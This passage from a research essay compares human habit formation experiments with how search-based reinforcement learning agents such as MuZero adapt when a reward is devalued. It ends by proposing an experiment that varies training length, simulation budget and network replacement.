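Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, since someone who feels full may still want to earn M&Ms for later. They therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After training, they told participants that one of the two would now lose them money.

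Of the 107 people in this experiment, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Longer training again did not make people less sensitive to the devaluation. A cluster analysis put 71 people in a group that changed its behaviour strongly, and this group included 77% of those who trained for three days and 56% of those who trained for one. If one day of training had already produced habits as strong as they could get, most people in both training conditions should have carried on as before.

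People who rated the devalued outcome as less pleasant also changed their behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from Pool and colleagues (a correlation of 0.20) and from a brain-scanning study that had also used snacks (0.28). These correlations are weak and leave much of the difference between people unexplained, but they show why an experimenter should check that the outcome has lost its value for each participant before calling the behaviour a habit.

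The same check matters for artificial agents. In the LoCA experiments, DreamerV2 kept going to T1 while its reward model still overestimated the reward there. It was pursuing an outcome it still predicted to be valuable, like someone saving M&Ms for later.

### Habits on a phone and under time pressure

Three days of laboratory training may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form an everyday habit, with a range of 18 to 254 days. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) moved the experiment to people's own phones, where they could open a game at any time of day and dig for gold worth real money. Each visit cost one unit of gold, and a successful one earned 15. The game devalued the gold by notifying players that their warehouse was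 full for the rest of the day, so any more gold they found would be worthless.

This happened on day 3 for one group and on day 10 for two others. Gera and colleagues' regression implies that the first group then made about 88% fewer visits than on the day before, while the other two made about 77% and 72% fewer. Longer training therefore reduced sensitivity to the devaluation, but even the groups with long training made far fewer visits after it.

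The result is less certain than it sounds. The statistical model that Gera and colleagues had registered in advance did not fit the data, so they chose another. Average scores for how far each person had adapted were almost the same after short and long training (0.47 and 0.45). More people stopped visiting altogether after long training than after short training, though this difference could easily have been due to chance.

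A habit may also not show because people have time to overrule it. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with longer training were more biased towards the responses they had practised most, but mainly when they answered within about half a second to a second. After 2.5 to 3 seconds, the effect had largely disappeared.

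This is the human result that most resembles the prediction for MuZero. Thinking time has a similar role to the simulation budget, so a large budget could hide the effect of long training, just as a few seconds of thought did in people. An experiment with only one large budget might therefore find no effect of training length even if the policy network had become much harder to override.

### Three theories of how practice creates habits

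Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain has a planning system and a system of stored values. Each estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and the one with the lower uncertainty controls the action. Early in training this is the planner, because it can combine a few experiences of different parts of the environment. The stored values become more reliable with practice, while the planner still makes errors when it looks many steps ahead. Control therefore passes to the stored values, especially for actions far from the reward. After a devaluation, the stored values are wrong, but their estimated uncertainty has not yet risen.

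Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), whose *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* supplied the simulated devaluation test described earlier, add the cost of thinking. In their theory, an animal plans only if

expected gain from planning > R · τ

where R is the average reward it earns per second and τ is the time that planning takes. Suppose an animal earns 0.1 units of reward per second and needs two seconds to plan. Planning then costs 0.2 units. If the animal is unsure which action is better, planning might improve its choice by 0.5 units, which makes it worthwhile. After long training it is almost certain, the expected gain falls to 0.05, and it acts at once. It has no reason to expect that planning would reveal a change.

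MuZero has no such mechanism for deciding whether to plan or act immediately. It doesn't estimate which of its parts is more certain or take into account how long a search takes. It runs the same number of simulations on its first move as on its millionth. Long training therefore can't make MuZero stop searching, although it can change the prior, the value estimates and the model the search uses.

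An engineer could accidentally give MuZero a similar mechanism by letting it skip its search, to save computation, whenever the policy network gives one action a probability above 0.95. With longer training, the agent would search less and less often. After a devaluation, it would act without searching in the states where its old policy most strongly favored one action.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) dispense with stored values in their account of habit, *Habits without values*. They propose that taking an action in a state strengthens the habit of taking it there, whatever reward follows:

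H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + η · [chosen(a) − H(s,a)]

H is the strength of the habit, η is the learning rate, and chosen(a) is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. With η = 0.1, a habit that starts at 0 reaches 0.65 after ten repetitions and 0.99 after fifty. A separate planning system tracks what the outcomes are worth, and an arbitrator sets how much each system influences the action.

De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that fit this view better than the other two views. People who relied more on model-based learning in a separate task were more sensitive to devaluation, but how much they relied on model-free learning made no difference. If habits came from stored reward values, people who relied more on model-free learning, which uses those values, should have been less sensitive.

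MuZero's policy network learns in much the same way as H, since its loss contains no reward. But the network imitates how the search divided its visits, so it starts to change as soon as the search tries a new action, even if the agent still takes the old one. H can strengthen the habit for a new action only after the agent takes it. Unlike H, the policy network also guides the search instead of competing with it.

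### Does the prior keep getting sharper?

We can measure the sharpness of a prior by its *entropy*, −Σₐ P(a) · log₂P(a). With two actions, the entropy is 1 bit if both are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The table uses Grill and colleagues' formula for the search's result to calculate how quickly entropy could fall at the junction in the maze, where the left turn is worth 1 and the right turn 0.5. The calculation assumes 50 simulations per search, correct values, and a network that imitates each result perfectly before the next search. The figures were not measured in a trained agent.

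| Rounds of search and imitation | Prior for the right turn | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.0095 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.0024 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.007 |

Once the prior is small, each round divides it by about four. A real PUCT search with 50 simulations and no noise stops visiting the right turn once the prior falls below about 0.13, so the training target becomes 0.

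A real network doesn't reach that target at once, because its corrections shrink as it gets closer. Suppose training adjusts the scores behind the two probabilities in small steps of constant size. If z is the difference between the scores, the prior for the right turn is about e⁻ᶻ when it is small, and training increases z at a rate proportional to that prior:

dz/dt = k · e⁻ᶻ, so eᶻ ≈ k·t and P ≈ 1/(k·t)

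Here t is training time and k depends on the learning rate. After ten times as much training, a neglected action's prior is about ten times smaller. The number of simulations needed to try that action grows roughly with the inverse square of its prior, so the agent could need up to a hundred times as many simulations.

Two parts of the training process limit this. The loss includes a penalty on large weights, which stops z from growing indefinitely. Noise at the root also gives neglected actions some visits. If noise makes up a quarter of the root prior and each search runs 800 simulations, the right turn would still get about eight visits, so its training target would stay near 1%. With 50 simulations, it would often get no visits.

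An agent trained with small searches may therefore become harder to redirect than one trained with large searches, even if both play equally well. Longer training should also matter less once the prior stops falling. A learning rate that decreases over time, as in many training runs, would slow the fall further.

The MuZero agents that He and colleagues saved would be well suited to measuring this. An experimenter could give every saved network the same set of states and record the entropy of its prior and the lowest probability the prior assigns to any action. Comparing the agents with and without search would not isolate the sharpness of the prior, because the result would also depend on the quality of the model and the value estimates.

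### Slower learning is a separate problem

Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed that agents can rely too heavily on their earliest experience. In one experiment, they trained an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 pieces of experience, then let it continue as usual, and it never recovered. Periodically resetting the last layers of a network while keeping its stored experience improved several agents.

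In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish between a new pair of image classes. With standard training, accuracy could fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model.

In a devaluation test, however, the networks don't learn. An agent that has lost much of its ability to learn could still replan perfectly, because its search can use a new reward without changing any weights. Another agent could fail the test but recover after a few minutes of further training.

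In experiments that let an agent learn after the reward changes, it is hard to tell whether its old policy is guiding the search or its networks are slow to learn. Either could explain why an agent with long training takes longer to recover in Phase 3 of the LoCA test. Switching learning off would distinguish the two explanations.

### A test that varies training length

A fuller version of Schulz and Scheuber's proposed test could also identify which part of the agent caused a failure to adapt. It could use the two-reward version of Tamassia and Böhmer's mazes suggested earlier, with rewards of 1 and 0.5.

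The agent would have separate policy, value and reward networks, each taking the agent's position in the maze as input, and its search would use the maze's true layout. The networks are separate so that the experimenter can replace one without changing the others. This is harder in MuZero because its outputs depend on hidden states that another agent's network could not use. The experimenter would have to keep the part that produces the hidden states and train new outputs for it.

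The experiment would vary four things:

- **Training length.** The experimenter saves a copy of the agent when its performance stops improving, and again after 3, 10 and 30 times as much training. Starting at that point avoids a problem in de Wit and colleagues' shock experiment, where the group with two trials per signal may not have fully learned the task.
- **Simulation budget.** Each copy is tested with 10, 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 simulations per move, with learning and root noise switched off.
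- **Reward change.** The larger reward stays at 1 as a control, or drops to 0.25, 0 or −1.
- **Replacement of networks.** Each of the three networks is either the old one or a new one that has trained under the changed reward, which gives eight combinations.

Each trained agent would take 640 tests, but they are short and need no further training. Twenty agents with different random seeds would show how much the results vary. The main measure would be the smallest budget at which an agent chooses the better outcome in at least half of its tests. The experimenter would also record the entropy of the prior and how often the search reached a real reward.

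The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of longer training | What restores the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The old prior steers the search | The necessary budget rises until the prior stops getting sharper | A new policy network |
| The value estimates are out of date | Little effect once the values have settled; extra simulations help only if they reach the real rewards | A new value network |
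| The agent has not learned the new reward | Little effect; a larger budget does not help | A new reward network |
| The networks have become slow to learn | None while learning is off | Nothing in this test; the problem appears only when learning resumes |

The test needs all eight combinations because more than one old network may contribute to the failure. MuZero's learned model is less accurate for unfamiliar actions, so an agent that planned with it instead of the true layout might fail even with three new networks.

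Another group of agents would test the effect of imitation more directly. Their policy networks would stop training when performance levelled off, while the agents kept playing and updating their other networks. If imitation makes agents harder to redirect, the extra play should have little effect on this group. Agents in a second group could skip the search whenever their policy network was more than 95% confident. If arbitration explains the effect of practice, these agents should fail more often after longer training, however large a search they are allowed.

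After the frozen tests, the experimenter would switch learning back on for copies of every agent and measure how long each took to recover. The experimenter would first reset the last layers of some copies. If only the agents with long training recovered faster after a reset, even when their priors had been no sharper than the other agents' priors, loss of plasticity would be the likely cause.
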